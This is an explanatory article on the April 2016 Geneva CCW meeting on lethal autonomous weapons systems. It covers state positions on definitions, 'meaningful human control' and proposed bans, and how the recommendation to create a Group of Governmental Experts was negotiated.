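# The April 2016 Geneva meeting on lethal autonomous weapons and the creation of the Group of Governmental Experts

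## Why did states meet in Geneva in April 2016 to discuss autonomous weapons?

From 11 to 15 April 2016, government delegations met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the diplomats' term for weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. The German ambassador Michael Biontino chaired the meeting, the third on the subject in three years. The delegations agreed to recommend a formal working body called a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and the treaty's parties created one on 16 December 2016.

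States had no agreed definition of LAWS in 2016, and the description above covers more weapons than they meant to discuss. Some missile defences, sentry guns and loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find something to hit) could already pick and attack targets once a soldier had switched them on. *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, a survey by Davis, Boulanin and colleagues for the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, notes that the CCW talks left such systems aside in favour of more futuristic ones. Participants generally agreed that the weapons under discussion did not exist yet, and much of the argument was about whether that was a reason to act early or to wait.

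### How the treaty works

The CCW is a framework convention whose main text holds general provisions, such as the rules for joining it, while separate protocols contain the bans. States adopted three protocols in 1980, on weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, and on incendiary weapons. They added a fourth on blinding lasers in 1995 and a fifth on unexploded munitions in 2003. Any party may propose another at any time, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written by a former US delegate in August 2026, adds that the parties must hold a negotiating conference if a majority of them, and at least 18, want one.

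Formally, a majority can open negotiations, but in practice the parties decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which cites that opinion, blames the rule for lowest-common-denominator outcomes, since one government can block what all the others accept. Human Rights Watch was arguing for moving the subject to another forum, but its description of the rule is accurate. Consensus may also help keep the states with the most advanced armed forces in the talks. The 123 parties in 2016 included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and some of them would probably be less willing to take part in a forum that could outvote them.

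The parties meet every year to decide on the next year's work. About every five years they also hold a Review Conference, where they go over the whole treaty and consider new protocols. The fifth was due in December 2016.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The blinding laser protocol was the favourite precedent of those who supported a ban on autonomous weapons. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) tells its history from inside the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had pushed for it. Sweden and Switzerland first proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal in 1986, but failed, partly because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on how the lasers damaged eyes and how blindness affected the victims. When a Group of Governmental Experts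 (GGE) began preparing the CCW's First Review Conference, it dealt mainly with landmines, and lasers were added to the agenda only because Sweden kept pressing for it. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol and only the United States opposed one.

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco marketed a portable laser, a weapon once considered science fiction, at an arms fair. Its leaflet advertised the laser's ability to injure an enemy's eyes. An American rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre was close to production. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the US defense secretary announced support for a ban. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. According to Doswald-Beck, this was the first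 time since 1868 that states had prohibited a weapon before anyone used it in battle.

The protocol is narrower than often assumed. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, but does not cover range-finders and other military lasers. It also does not ban production, because four states objected that this would require verification. The comparison with autonomous weapons is weakest on this question of scope, because a laser built to blind is one recognisable device, whereas an autonomous weapon, as the former delegate writing for Just Security observes, is a weapon system defined by a set of capabilities. A state could accept the laser ban and give up very little, but it is much harder to say in advance what it would give up under a ban on autonomous weapons.

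Goldblat's *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* records that the landmine talks at the same conference broke down in Vienna in 1995 and needed two more sessions in 1996. They produced an amended protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them. In October 1996, 75 states that wanted a ban gathered in Ottawa, and the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. They adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1997, outside the CCW and under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote.

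Ten years later it happened again with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. At the Third Review Conference in November 2006, 26 states backed a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, but others rejected it. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, Norway announced a separate process on the last day, 17 November. In May 2008, a conference of 107 states in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

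Campaigners concluded that the CCW was a useful place to start and that states could leave it if it stalled. The United States, however, thought the Norwegian initiative had bypassed the proper channels, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British NGO Article 36. American diplomats later backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned some cluster munitions and permitted others. This time the CCW's consensus rule helped the ban's supporters. The protocol failed in November 2011, when more than 50 states declined to accept the text, according to Kimball's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*.

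China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, both of which were negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Human Rights Watch argues that the treaties work anyway, because they stigmatize the weapons and have led to the destruction of more than 55 million anti-personnel mines and 99 per cent of declared cluster munition stocks. It is doubtful how far this argument applies to autonomous weapons. Landmines were cheap and dozens of countries had them, so a treaty without the great powers could still eliminate many of them. The states likely to build autonomous weapons first were the same ones that had stayed out of the earlier treaties, which gave everyone a reason to try the CCW first.

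### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Autonomous weapons first came before the UN as a human rights issue. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. He asked states for a moratorium on developing them and for a "collective pause" (Article 36, *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*). He also conceded that such weapons might in some circumstances save lives by being more precise. Pakistan recommended banning them outright, arguing that nobody could restrict the weapons once they existed. Several others mainly wanted the topic moved to another forum. According to UN Geneva's summary (2013), the European Union preferred arms control forums, Austria thought the Council was not an adequate mechanism, and the United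 States said the issue was outside the Council's core expertise. Heyns had wanted disarmament and human rights bodies to share it.

The French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was chairing the CCW's annual meeting in 2013, and on 11 November he proposed a three-day informal meeting on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) describes the negotiations over the wording. India asked for a phrase tying the talks to the objectives and purposes of the CCW, and got it. Cuba wanted to remove "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, which could have opened weapons already in service to scrutiny. Cuba and China gave way, and on 15 November the parties adopted the mandate and lengthened the meeting to four days.

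A new coalition of NGOs, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had been pressing for a preemptive ban since earlier that year. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, wrote the fullest public accounts of the meetings that followed. The first, chaired by Simon-Michel, took place from 13 to 16 May 2014 with 86 or 87 states present; *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) gives both figures. Two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated whether autonomous weapons were desirable. Five states called for a ban, and many more spoke of the need to keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, a phrase that remained central to the talks.

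The parties renewed the mandate in November 2014, and Biontino chaired a second meeting from 13 to 17 April 2015. The campaign counted 90 states and 30 invited speakers there. By then it was asking for a different kind of meeting, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), to be followed by a decision at the 2016 Review Conference to negotiate a sixth protocol (Wareham 2015, *Report on Activities*).

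### Informal talks or a formal group

The experts at an informal meeting of experts are invited speakers, most of them academics, whose talks start the discussion. The chair then writes a report in a personal capacity, which does not commit any government to anything. A GGE is larger and less technical than its name suggests. Its members are all the parties to the CCW, and UNODA lists states outside the treaty, international organisations, NGOs and academics among those who may attend. The group works under a mandate from the parties and adopts its reports by consensus, which means that no government present objected to any sentence in them. Key documents are also translated into the UN's official languages, which helps smaller delegations take part.

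The bigger difference was in what people expected a GGE to produce. GGEs had prepared the CCW's work on landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions, and a GGE had sent the draft laser protocol to the 1995 conference. Campaigners therefore saw a GGE as the route to a treaty, and a government that wanted no treaty could see it the same way. But a GGE did not always lead to one. The Acronym Institute notes that the parties agreed in 2006 on a GGE to deal with cluster munitions, and the years of talks that followed produced no protocol. A formal group may also do no more than hold discussions. *The International Discussion Continues* (Just Security, 2016), written by two participants in the April 2016 meeting, reported that Russia warned at the close of the week that it might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a discussion venue.

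Russia had taken that position at the annual meeting of 12 and 13 November 2015. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* records that at least eleven states, among them Austria, China, Mexico, the Netherlands and Switzerland, asked there for more formal discussions. (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the campaign.) Russia answered that it was "premature to step up the mandate" because the technology was still virtual and had no working models. Decisions required consensus, so Russia's objection was enough to block a GGE for the time being.

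The parties settled on a third informal meeting with one new provision. The mandate of 13 November 2015, which UNODA reproduces, repeats the formula of earlier years and adds that the meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", for the Fifth Review Conference to consider. The provision was cautious, since the meeting did not have to recommend anything, any state could block a recommendation, and the Review Conference could ignore one. Ravinatha Aryasinha, the Sri Lankan ambassador who presided, nonetheless welcomed "the stepping up of the mandate" in UNODA's *CCW Meeting Takes Forward Mandate on Laws and Paves the Way* (2015). The campaign also saw an improvement, but complained of the CCW's habit to "go slow and aim low".

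Aryasinha had the better of this, I think most readers of the two earlier mandates would agree.

The meetings in 2014 and 2015 each produced only a chair's report, which governments had to use as the starting point for negotiations at the next annual meeting. In April 2016, delegations could instead adopt a text by consensus, eight months before the Review Conference.

### The week of 11 to 15 April

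Attendance was high for an informal meeting. The campaign's *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) counted 94 states: 82 parties to the CCW, one signatory that had not ratified it, and 11 non-signatories. The 82 parties were two-thirds of the treaty's 123. The campaign's figure of "more than three-quarters" is correct only if the other 12 states are included. China, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States each sent more than six people, several of them from their capitals. The ICRC and UN agencies took part, and the campaign brought 40 people from a dozen organisations.

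Before the meeting, Biontino issued a "food for thought" paper and invited states to set out their policies in writing. Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland did so, and the ICRC submitted a working paper for the first time. Biontino ran the opening debate and the closing session himself and left the sessions in between to eight "friends of the chair", the ambassadors of Chile, Colombia, Finland, France, Sierra Leone, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Switzerland.

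The meeting had 34 invited speakers, 12 of them women; in 2014 all 18 had been men. According to the programme published by UNODA, the sessions covered, in order, the state of autonomous technology, possible working definitions, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), human rights and ethics, and security. Heyns, whose report had started the process three years earlier, spoke in the session on human rights. The last substantive item, on Friday, was the "possible adoption of consensual recommendations", which the mandates of 2014 and 2015 had not provided for.

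## What did states and NGOs argue for at the meeting?

The delegations disagreed about which weapons they were discussing, how much control people should keep over them, and whether new law was needed. Wareham's account of what delegations said comes from the campaign for a ban, but some governments' own words are available elsewhere. The United States published its opening statement, and a British minister explained his government's position in a letter the next month. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), published in Ethics & International Affairs by a participant who thought a ban unrealistic, quotes the French statements at length.

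### Which weapons?

Ten countries presented detailed definitions on Tuesday 12 April, more than at either earlier meeting. Britain's, the most demanding, required a LAWS to be capable of "understanding, interpreting and applying higher level intent and direction", as quoted by Wareham. Such a system would understand what its commander wanted and why, and would then act, or call off an action, without human oversight. No machine could do this in 2016. Britain also said that existing highly automated weapons should not be part of the discussion.

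France also had in mind a future weapon that would move by itself, adapt to its surroundings, choose a target and fire lethal munitions without anyone approving the shot. It would have no link at all to the chain of command. Because it could learn while operating, nobody could entirely predict what it would do.

Switzerland's working definition covered any weapon that could carry out tasks governed by international humanitarian law (IHL) "in partial or full replacement of a human", notably in the targeting cycle, the sequence in which armed forces find, choose and strike their targets. The Swiss questioned whether the word "lethal" was needed, since a weapon may also attack property. They did not try to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones because they thought it was too early to do so.

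Richard Moyes of the British NGO Article 36 defined LAWS by what he wanted to prevent: "weapons systems with elements of autonomy operating without meaningful human control".

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition already in service, illustrates how much the choice mattered, though the delegations did not go through weapons one by one. A crew launches Harpy towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone circles until its sensor detects a type of radar signal it is programmed to recognise, then dives onto the radar and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody approves the strike on that particular radar.

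The Harpy drone falls outside the British definition because it matches signals and does not understand a commander's intentions. It probably falls outside the French definition too because, although nobody validates the strike, the drone does not learn and performs one fairly predictable task. The Swiss definition covers it because Harpy picks out targets in a soldier's place, and IHL regulates that task.

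Under Moyes's definition, whether a crew keeps enough control of Harpy depends on how it uses the weapon. His paper for the meeting (Article 36, 2016) argued that in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer flight always mean less control. A crew might keep enough control if it sends Harpy for twenty minutes over a patch of desert it has just surveyed, but probably not if it leaves the weapon circling for hours over a region with civilian radars.

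A ban based on the British or French definition would therefore not have covered Harpy or any other weapon that armies owned in 2016. Moyes's version would have banned some uses of Harpy. The Swiss definition would have covered Harpy entirely, but Switzerland was not proposing a ban.

Campaigners suspected that some states had deliberately defined LAWS narrowly. Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will argued that some states had chosen definitions so futuristic that they would exclude any weapon those states might build, and named Harpy and Britain's experimental Taranis drone as signs that LAWS were closer than claimed (Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*). The NGO Article 36 made the same complaint about Taranis, whose trials had included locating and engaging targets, in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under a narrow definition,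 Britain could also renounce LAWS permanently without cancelling any of its programmes. Britain later dropped its language about higher-level intent, which UNA-UK, a British member of the campaign, had found closer to science fiction than to policy.

The United States had a reasonable argument for keeping existing weapons out of the talks. Speaking for the US delegation in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) excluded remotely piloted aircraft, homing torpedoes and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis because the mandate covered "emerging technologies". Armed forces use such defences against missiles that may arrive too fast for a person to aim at each one. The United States did not think the talks needed a definition yet, only a clearer idea of their scope.

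The ICRC used the broadest definition of all, covering any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It included existing weapons in order to learn from them, and did not ask anyone to give up the systems it covered. According to ICRC (2016), people can control existing systems because the systems do one task, mostly against objects, in a limited place and for a limited time, and because an operator can usually switch them off. At a meeting of experts it convened in March, the ICRC stressed that the definition was not a basis for prohibition, but some participants still thought it too broad to use for regulation (ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016)).

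China, India and Russia offered no definition. China said one was difficult to find and asked whether states could agree on a system's functions, targets and scenarios of use. India called the proposed definitions "self-serving", saying their sponsors wanted either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them. Russia called the matter complex and asked what meaningful human control and lethality meant, but it found the Swiss proposal interesting enough to discuss.

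### How much human control?

According to Just Security, most of the states present had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it required. The NGO Article 36 had coined the phrase, basing it on two premises. The first was that people broadly reject the idea of a machine applying force with no human control. The second was that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without really understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. Article 36 concluded that people must have some control and that it must be substantial. The word "meaningful" was a placeholder for details that states still had to work out.

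Moyes proposed what the details should cover. The technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. The commander should have accurate information about the objective, the weapon and the place where it will operate, including whether civilians are there. A person should decide to use the weapon while that information is still current, and should be able to intervene if it runs for long. People must be accountable for the system, including those who build and maintain it.

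The underlying legal argument is that IHL addresses human beings. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets many of the rules on targeting, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call the attack off if circumstances change. They must make these judgements for each attack. On this reading, a machine that went from one attack to the next without a person judging each would conflict with the structure of the law, even if its aim were perfect.

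Moyes conceded that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, but he saw a danger in this. If a weapon can roam for days, its owner will be tempted to call the whole mission a single attack and make only one legal judgement, at the start. The rules would remain in force but protect civilians less and less. This argument is stronger than the claim that a computer could never tell a soldier from a civilian, because it does not depend on predicting how capable machines will become.

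The United States and Britain objected that the phrase "meaningful human control" was subjective. Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016) reproduces a letter in which Tobias Ellwood, the British minister responsible for international security, wrote that what counts as meaningful is "an almost entirely subjective judgment". Moyes reasonably replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are equally vague until states say what they require. Jai Galliott, an invited speaker, unintentionally helped the critics by arguing that people could keep meaningful control even if they took no part in the decision to use lethal force, which is nearly the opposite of what Article 36 meant by the phrase.

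The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was no more exact, but it allowed people to exercise that judgement before the moment of attack. Meier said that the relationship between person and machine extends through a weapon's development and use and is "not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". Acheson reported that the United States also denied that one standard could fit every system. On this view, officers who test a weapon thoroughly, understand it and send it to a suitable place may have exercised enough judgement, even if none of them sees the target. The ban campaign, by contrast, wanted a person to control the selection of targets and each attack.

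Britain described an "intelligent partnership", in which autonomous systems assist a human who remains at the centre. Ellwood promised that British weapons would always be under human control, which sounds close to the campaigners' demand. Five British NGOs had asked the government on 6 April how a weapon would stay under control after its release, but he did not explain this in his reply.

France objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" for a different reason. It argued that if LAWS are fully autonomous by definition, then a weapon under meaningful control is not a LAWS, and the standard contradicts itself. Moyes would have accepted that a weapon under meaningful control is not a LAWS, since that follows from his own definition. They disagreed about whether uncontrolled weapons were a remote possibility or something armies could gradually end up with by letting existing systems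 operate for longer and over larger areas.

In its paper, the ICRC identified three stages at which people can exercise control over a weapon: when they develop it, when they decide to activate it, and while it is selecting and attacking targets. Nobody doubted that people would control the first two stages. For the ICRC, the open question was whether that could make up for little or no control at the third. It saw broad agreement that humans must keep control, but much less clarity about whether the reason was law, ethics or military prudence, which may call for different amounts of control.

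China raised the problem of swarms, asking how anyone could face tens of thousands of LAWS on a battlefield. Dan Saxon, a legal scholar from Leiden, answered that no human and no machine interface could. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics within the campaign, said that meaningful control over such a swarm was impossible.

### Ban, regulate or rely on existing law?

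By the end of the week the campaign counted 14 supporters of a pre-emptive ban. Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua joined during the meeting. Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe had called for one earlier. Five more followed later in 2016. Algeria wanted a treaty covering everything from design and testing to transfer and use. Mexico was willing to negotiate outside the CCW. Cuba thought states should prohibit fully autonomous weapons but needed only to regulate semi-autonomous ones.

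Costa Rica argued that machines should not make decisions about human life because they are amoral and do not die. It also cited the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states could act before anyone built the weapon. Heyns told the meeting that autonomous weapons reduce people to objects. The sceptical participant writing for Ethics & International Affairs replied that an indiscriminate bombardment by humans could kill far more civilians than a targeted strike by a machine, and asked whether dignity would still be a reason to prefer the bombardment. This is a fair question about consequences, but it does not settle much because IHL already forbids indiscriminate bombardment.

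Bonnie Docherty, representing Human Rights Watch, argued that under most circumstances no person could be held legally responsible for unlawful harm by a lethal autonomous weapon (Acheson 2016, *Laws for LAWS*). Commanders answer for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Docherty argued that a commander could not have foreseen a machine's unforeseeable act and cannot punish a machine at all. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's clinic also argued in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that only a prohibition could guarantee human control over individual attacks.

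Britain answered that the commander who deploys the weapon would be responsible, as with any other weapon. The ICRC accepted that programmers and commanders might lack the knowledge or intent required for a conviction, but thought a court could find a commander reckless for knowingly deploying a weapon with unpredictable effects. States would remain liable in any case. This narrows the accountability gap Docherty described but does not quite close it, because a weapon that behaved well in every test could still do something nobody expected.

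The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, to which Human Rights Watch and Article 36 both belonged, tried to turn widespread talk of human control into support for a treaty. Thomas Nash argued in Article 36's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* that anyone who accepts that weapons need human control must also accept a ban on weapons without it. The argument is sound under his organisation's definition, which is presumably one reason why several governments did not adopt that definition.

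Israel rejected a pre-emptive ban and proposed a step-by-step approach. It said LAWS might bring military and humanitarian benefits. The United States argued that IHL does not prohibit autonomy and that autonomy could often improve respect for the law, for instance through greater precision. It said its 2012 directive neither encouraged nor prohibited LAWS. Canada did not believe a ban was the best approach "now". Italy and Switzerland called a ban premature.

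Ellwood gave three reasons against a treaty. He said that existing IHL was sufficient and that a new treaty might imply it was not. He also said that autonomous technology could have legitimate uses, such as more precise weapons, disaster relief and logistics. Finally, he argued that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define", since states could not agree whether a ban would cover weapons already in service. The last reason is the strongest, although Britain's own definition contributed to the difficulty over definitions.

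France considered a preventive prohibition premature because nobody could show that weapons which did not exist would break the law. It said they might even respect IHL better than humans in some circumstances. But France also thought fully autonomous weapons would be militarily useless, since commanders need to know what their forces are doing and keep control of them. Egypt asked why it was difficult to ban LAWS first if everyone agreed that they did not exist, and why states without such weapons needed national policies on them. The sceptics' best reply was that a loosely worded ban might also prohibit things they wanted.

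The Netherlands announced that it would not support deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control. It could not support a moratorium either, because it thought one might slow useful civilian technology without effectively stopping the weapons. It promised to review the policy in five years.

Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based approach", which meant working out what a machine could lawfully do from what IHL already requires of anyone using force. Canada and New Zealand welcomed the idea. But in their working paper, the Swiss found it hard to conceive of a weapon that could, with the robotics of the day, reliably comply with all of IHL without any human control. They left open whether better technology would change that.

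The practical proposal with the most backing was to improve weapon reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Just Security listed 14 states, including Russia, Israel, Britain and the United States, that endorsed these reviews as critical to the lawful use of autonomous weapons. Meier asked the Review Conference to begin work on a non-binding document of best practices that any state developing advanced weapons could follow. He presented it as an interim step and said it would not endorse LAWS.

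China saw some value in legal reviews of new weapons but called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" with deficiencies. India asked how often the states that conducted them had rejected a weapon. The NGO Article 36 shared these doubts. It knew of fewer than thirty states with a review process, none of which had to publish its findings or submit to outside oversight. It argued that only a government interested in acquiring LAWS would review them, so the decision would rest with the party that wanted the weapon. Reviewers also tend to examine a particular weapon against explicit prohibitions, while the NGO was worried about a general shift in who controls force.

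The ICRC supported weapons reviews but pointed out that there was no standard method for testing whether an autonomous weapon was predictable, and no agreement on how predictable it had to be. A participant at the ICRC's March meeting had observed that a weapon that altered its own functioning would, in principle, need a new review after each change, because it would have become a new weapon.

China and Russia said little about what response they wanted. Wareham and Acheson, campaigners with an interest in pressing states to act, complained that the two spent the meeting reacting to others without explaining how they would deal with LAWS or what they were developing themselves. China did repeat a 2015 proposal to "preemptively ban certain evil weapons", but Wareham does not record whether it counted LAWS among them. Russia said that it strictly complied with its duty to review new weapons.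 India said more about the dangers, warning that LAWS could make conflicts between equally matched states more likely to escalate. On policy, it said only that the CCW served both to prevent and to regulate, and that it was unclear which applied to LAWS.

The ICRC asked states to set limits on autonomy but did not join the call for a ban, leaving open whether the limits would take the form of prohibition or regulation. Its concern was ethical as well as legal. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), it said that even if such weapons proved lawful, humanity might insist that people keep making the decisions to kill and destroy. It urged the parties to agree in December that their future work should determine where the limits lie.

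## How was the recommendation negotiated, and what did it say?

Tehmina Janjua, the Pakistani ambassador who was to preside over the Review Conference, opened the meeting on Monday 11 April. Biontino, as chair, then asked delegations what they expected the meeting to recommend. Thirty-five countries spoke in the general debate, and according to Wareham most of them expressly supported a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Nobody spoke against one, not even Russia, which had blocked the idea five months earlier. Delegations argued later in the week, off the record.

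### Four drafts in four days

Copies of Biontino's first draft circulated on Tuesday morning, while NGOs were still making their opening statements and asking for something stronger. He said everything in it came from the previous year's discussions and Monday's debate.

Three rounds of informal consultations followed, on Wednesday evening and during the lunch breaks on Thursday and Friday, taking more than four hours in all. Campaigners could attend, and Wareham used the first round to ask states to keep clear language on human control. Because the talks were off the record, outsiders cannot trace each change in the text to the government that wanted it.

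Vincent Boulanin, who attended the meeting and wrote the passage on autonomous weapons in the survey by Davis and colleagues, called the talks contentious. By his account, states first had to settle whether a GGE was the right format, and they also had to agree on what the group would work on. China and Russia expressed the strongest doubts about the format. Russia's doubts were familiar, but China's are harder to explain because it had been among the states asking for more formal discussions in November 2015.

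Biontino went through three versions of the recommendation before states accepted a fourth on Friday. Delegations spent much of that afternoon in bilateral talks while the formal session stopped and started. According to the UN's recording log, UNOG's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), he opened the session at 4:11 pm and suspended it after two minutes. He resumed at 4:53 for a short exchange on his summary report, then suspended the session again until 5:36.

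The public debate on the recommendations was brief. In a 25-second statement, China said it was not satisfied with the text but could live with it. India, which had questioned the value of weapon reviews earlier in the week, was "willing to live with" the draft's reference to them but wanted to add the words "in the context of LAWS". The meeting accepted the addition, which presumably kept the sentence from being read as endorsing such reviews for every kind of weapon. Cuba supported India and accepted the draft as a compromise.

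Russia spoke last before the decision. It called the recommendations "informal" and said that agreeing to them would "not prejudge the results to be achieved" at the Review Conference. It still considered more formal discussions premature, because the week had revealed "divergent and conflicting positions" on what the subject was and how far it extended. It also warned that it might yet leave the consensus. Russia thus kept its reasons for opposing a group in December, but it did not object to the text, and at about 5:50 pm Biontino brought down the gavel.

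### What the text committed states to

The recommendations said that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended GGE. This added nothing legally, since the conference could already create such a group or decline to. It mattered politically because a government that had joined the consensus in April would find it more awkward to block the group in December. Russia's insistence that nothing had been prejudged looks like an attempt to avoid that awkwardness.

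The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Recommendations are only advice, and "possible" meant that the group might not make any. The phrase did not specify what the options were for, and Just Security thought they could in theory range from further discussion to negotiating a ban. Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept this wording because it neither required nor ruled one out.

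The word "agree" was a step beyond the informal meetings of 2014 and 2015, where the invited experts and delegations had only exchanged views. But the group would work by consensus. Before a new protocol could exist, the Review Conference would have to create the group, the group would have to recommend negotiations, the parties would have to accept that recommendation, and the negotiators would have to adopt a text. In practice, one determined government could block any of these steps.

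The recommendations asked the group to identify the characteristics of LAWS and work out a working definition, and to consider how international law, especially international humanitarian law (IHL), applied to them. A long list of further topics followed:

- compliance with IHL and, where applicable, human rights law
- legal and political responsibility, and accountability
- ethical and moral questions
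- the effects on regional and global stability
- whether the weapons would lower the threshold for armed conflict
- the risk of an arms race
- the spread of the weapons, including to and by non-state groups
- related risks from cyber operations

The list covered most of what the delegations had discussed during the week. Just Security inferred from the breadth of the talks that states were still learning about the subject, since a body meant to regulate something specific would normally have a narrower agenda. The list also suited delegations that disagreed about priorities, because none of them had to give up its topic.

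The text described the subject as one of the CCW's "priorities", to be pursued "while not prejudging discussions in other fora". That left room for the Human Rights Council to discuss it, or for a separate treaty process like those that had produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

States did not agree on how long the group should meet. A footnote left the "appropriate period of time" to consultations before the Review Conference, including at a preparatory meeting from 31 August to 2 September. Wareham reported wide support for about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018, roughly twice the combined length of the three informal meetings. UNA-UK reported that the group would meet for six weeks if the Review Conference approved it, but the six weeks were only a proposal. In December the parties approved ten days of meetings, for 2017 only.

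### "Appropriate human involvement"

The recommendations used the phrase "appropriate human involvement" rather than "meaningful human control" or the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Biontino called the wording a "rapprochement" between the two positions, while Wareham found it awkward.

The recommendation affirmed the "critical importance" of "views on appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force", and of the question of delegating the use of such force. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control". An officer who switches on a weapon and walks away has been involved in whatever it does next, although campaigners would deny that the officer controls it. States also did not promise that people would be involved, since the text affirmed the importance of governments' views on involvement rather than of involvement itself. A state that wanted a person to approve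 every strike could agree to this wording, as could a state that thought careful testing before deployment was enough.

The phrase also referred only to lethal force, so read strictly, it did not cover attacks on radars or other equipment. Switzerland had pointed out that autonomous weapons could be used against property too.

### The chair's own report

Biontino also wrote a report on the meeting, which is easy to confuse with the recommendations because both carry the UN document number CCW/CONF.V/2. The recommendations had the consensus of the meeting, but Biontino wrote the report "in his personal capacity", as the mandate quoted by UNODA (2016) required. He based the 16-page draft on the oral summaries he had given during the week. China, India, the Netherlands and Britain commented on it on Friday afternoon, but the meeting did not adopt it. The final version is dated 10 June 2016.

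Davis and colleagues list the points on which Biontino thought views had converged. Delegations generally understood that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, and many thought they needed a working understanding of the weapons' characteristics before the discussion could advance. Delegations generally agreed that IHL applied fully to LAWS, as to any weapon, and that states would bear legal and political responsibility for their use. Biontino also saw a common understanding emerging that delegating decisions over human life and death to a machine would be morally unacceptable.

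The last point went much further than anything in the recommendations. If states had adopted it, supporters of a ban could have quoted it as an agreed principle. But it was Biontino's reading of the debate, and on Monday morning, before the general debate, he had described a similar shared perception that machines should not be given control of lethal force "without possibility of human intervention". Russia's closing remarks about conflicting positions suggest that some delegations saw less agreement than he did.

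The distinction mattered in December, when the Review Conference instructed the new group to adhere to "the agreed recommendations" in the document (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). The instruction did not cover Biontino's points of convergence.

### Was the mandate too weak?

Three days after the meeting, in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons as support for prohibition*, Acheson (2016) welcomed the prospect of a GGE but called the mandate "unambitious", saying it reflected neither the pace of technological development nor the urgency of keeping weapons under meaningful human control. Wareham also wanted the group to produce more than "options". The campaign supported further talks "but not at any cost", and said that if the Review Conference failed to continue the work in a substantial way, states could negotiate a ban elsewhere.

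The criticism of the wording is fair, but a much stronger text would probably not have won consensus. China was already dissatisfied with the version that states adopted, and Russia was threatening to leave the consensus if the group did more than talk. Even the length of the meetings, which had wide support, ended up in a footnote. A mandate to negotiate would almost certainly have failed. States might have accepted a mandate slightly firmer than the one they adopted, perhaps with a deadline, but it is impossible to know because the consultations were secret.

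The usual comparison is with the GGE that negotiated Protocol V, the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war, meaning the unexploded and abandoned munitions that conflicts leave behind. Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* (2016), written after the December decision, observes that this earlier group had a much stronger mandate, with authority to negotiate, and that the parties could have mentioned negotiations in the mandate on LAWS but did not. (It dates the adoption of Protocol V to 2006, which is when the protocol entered into force. The parties adopted it on 28 November 2003.)

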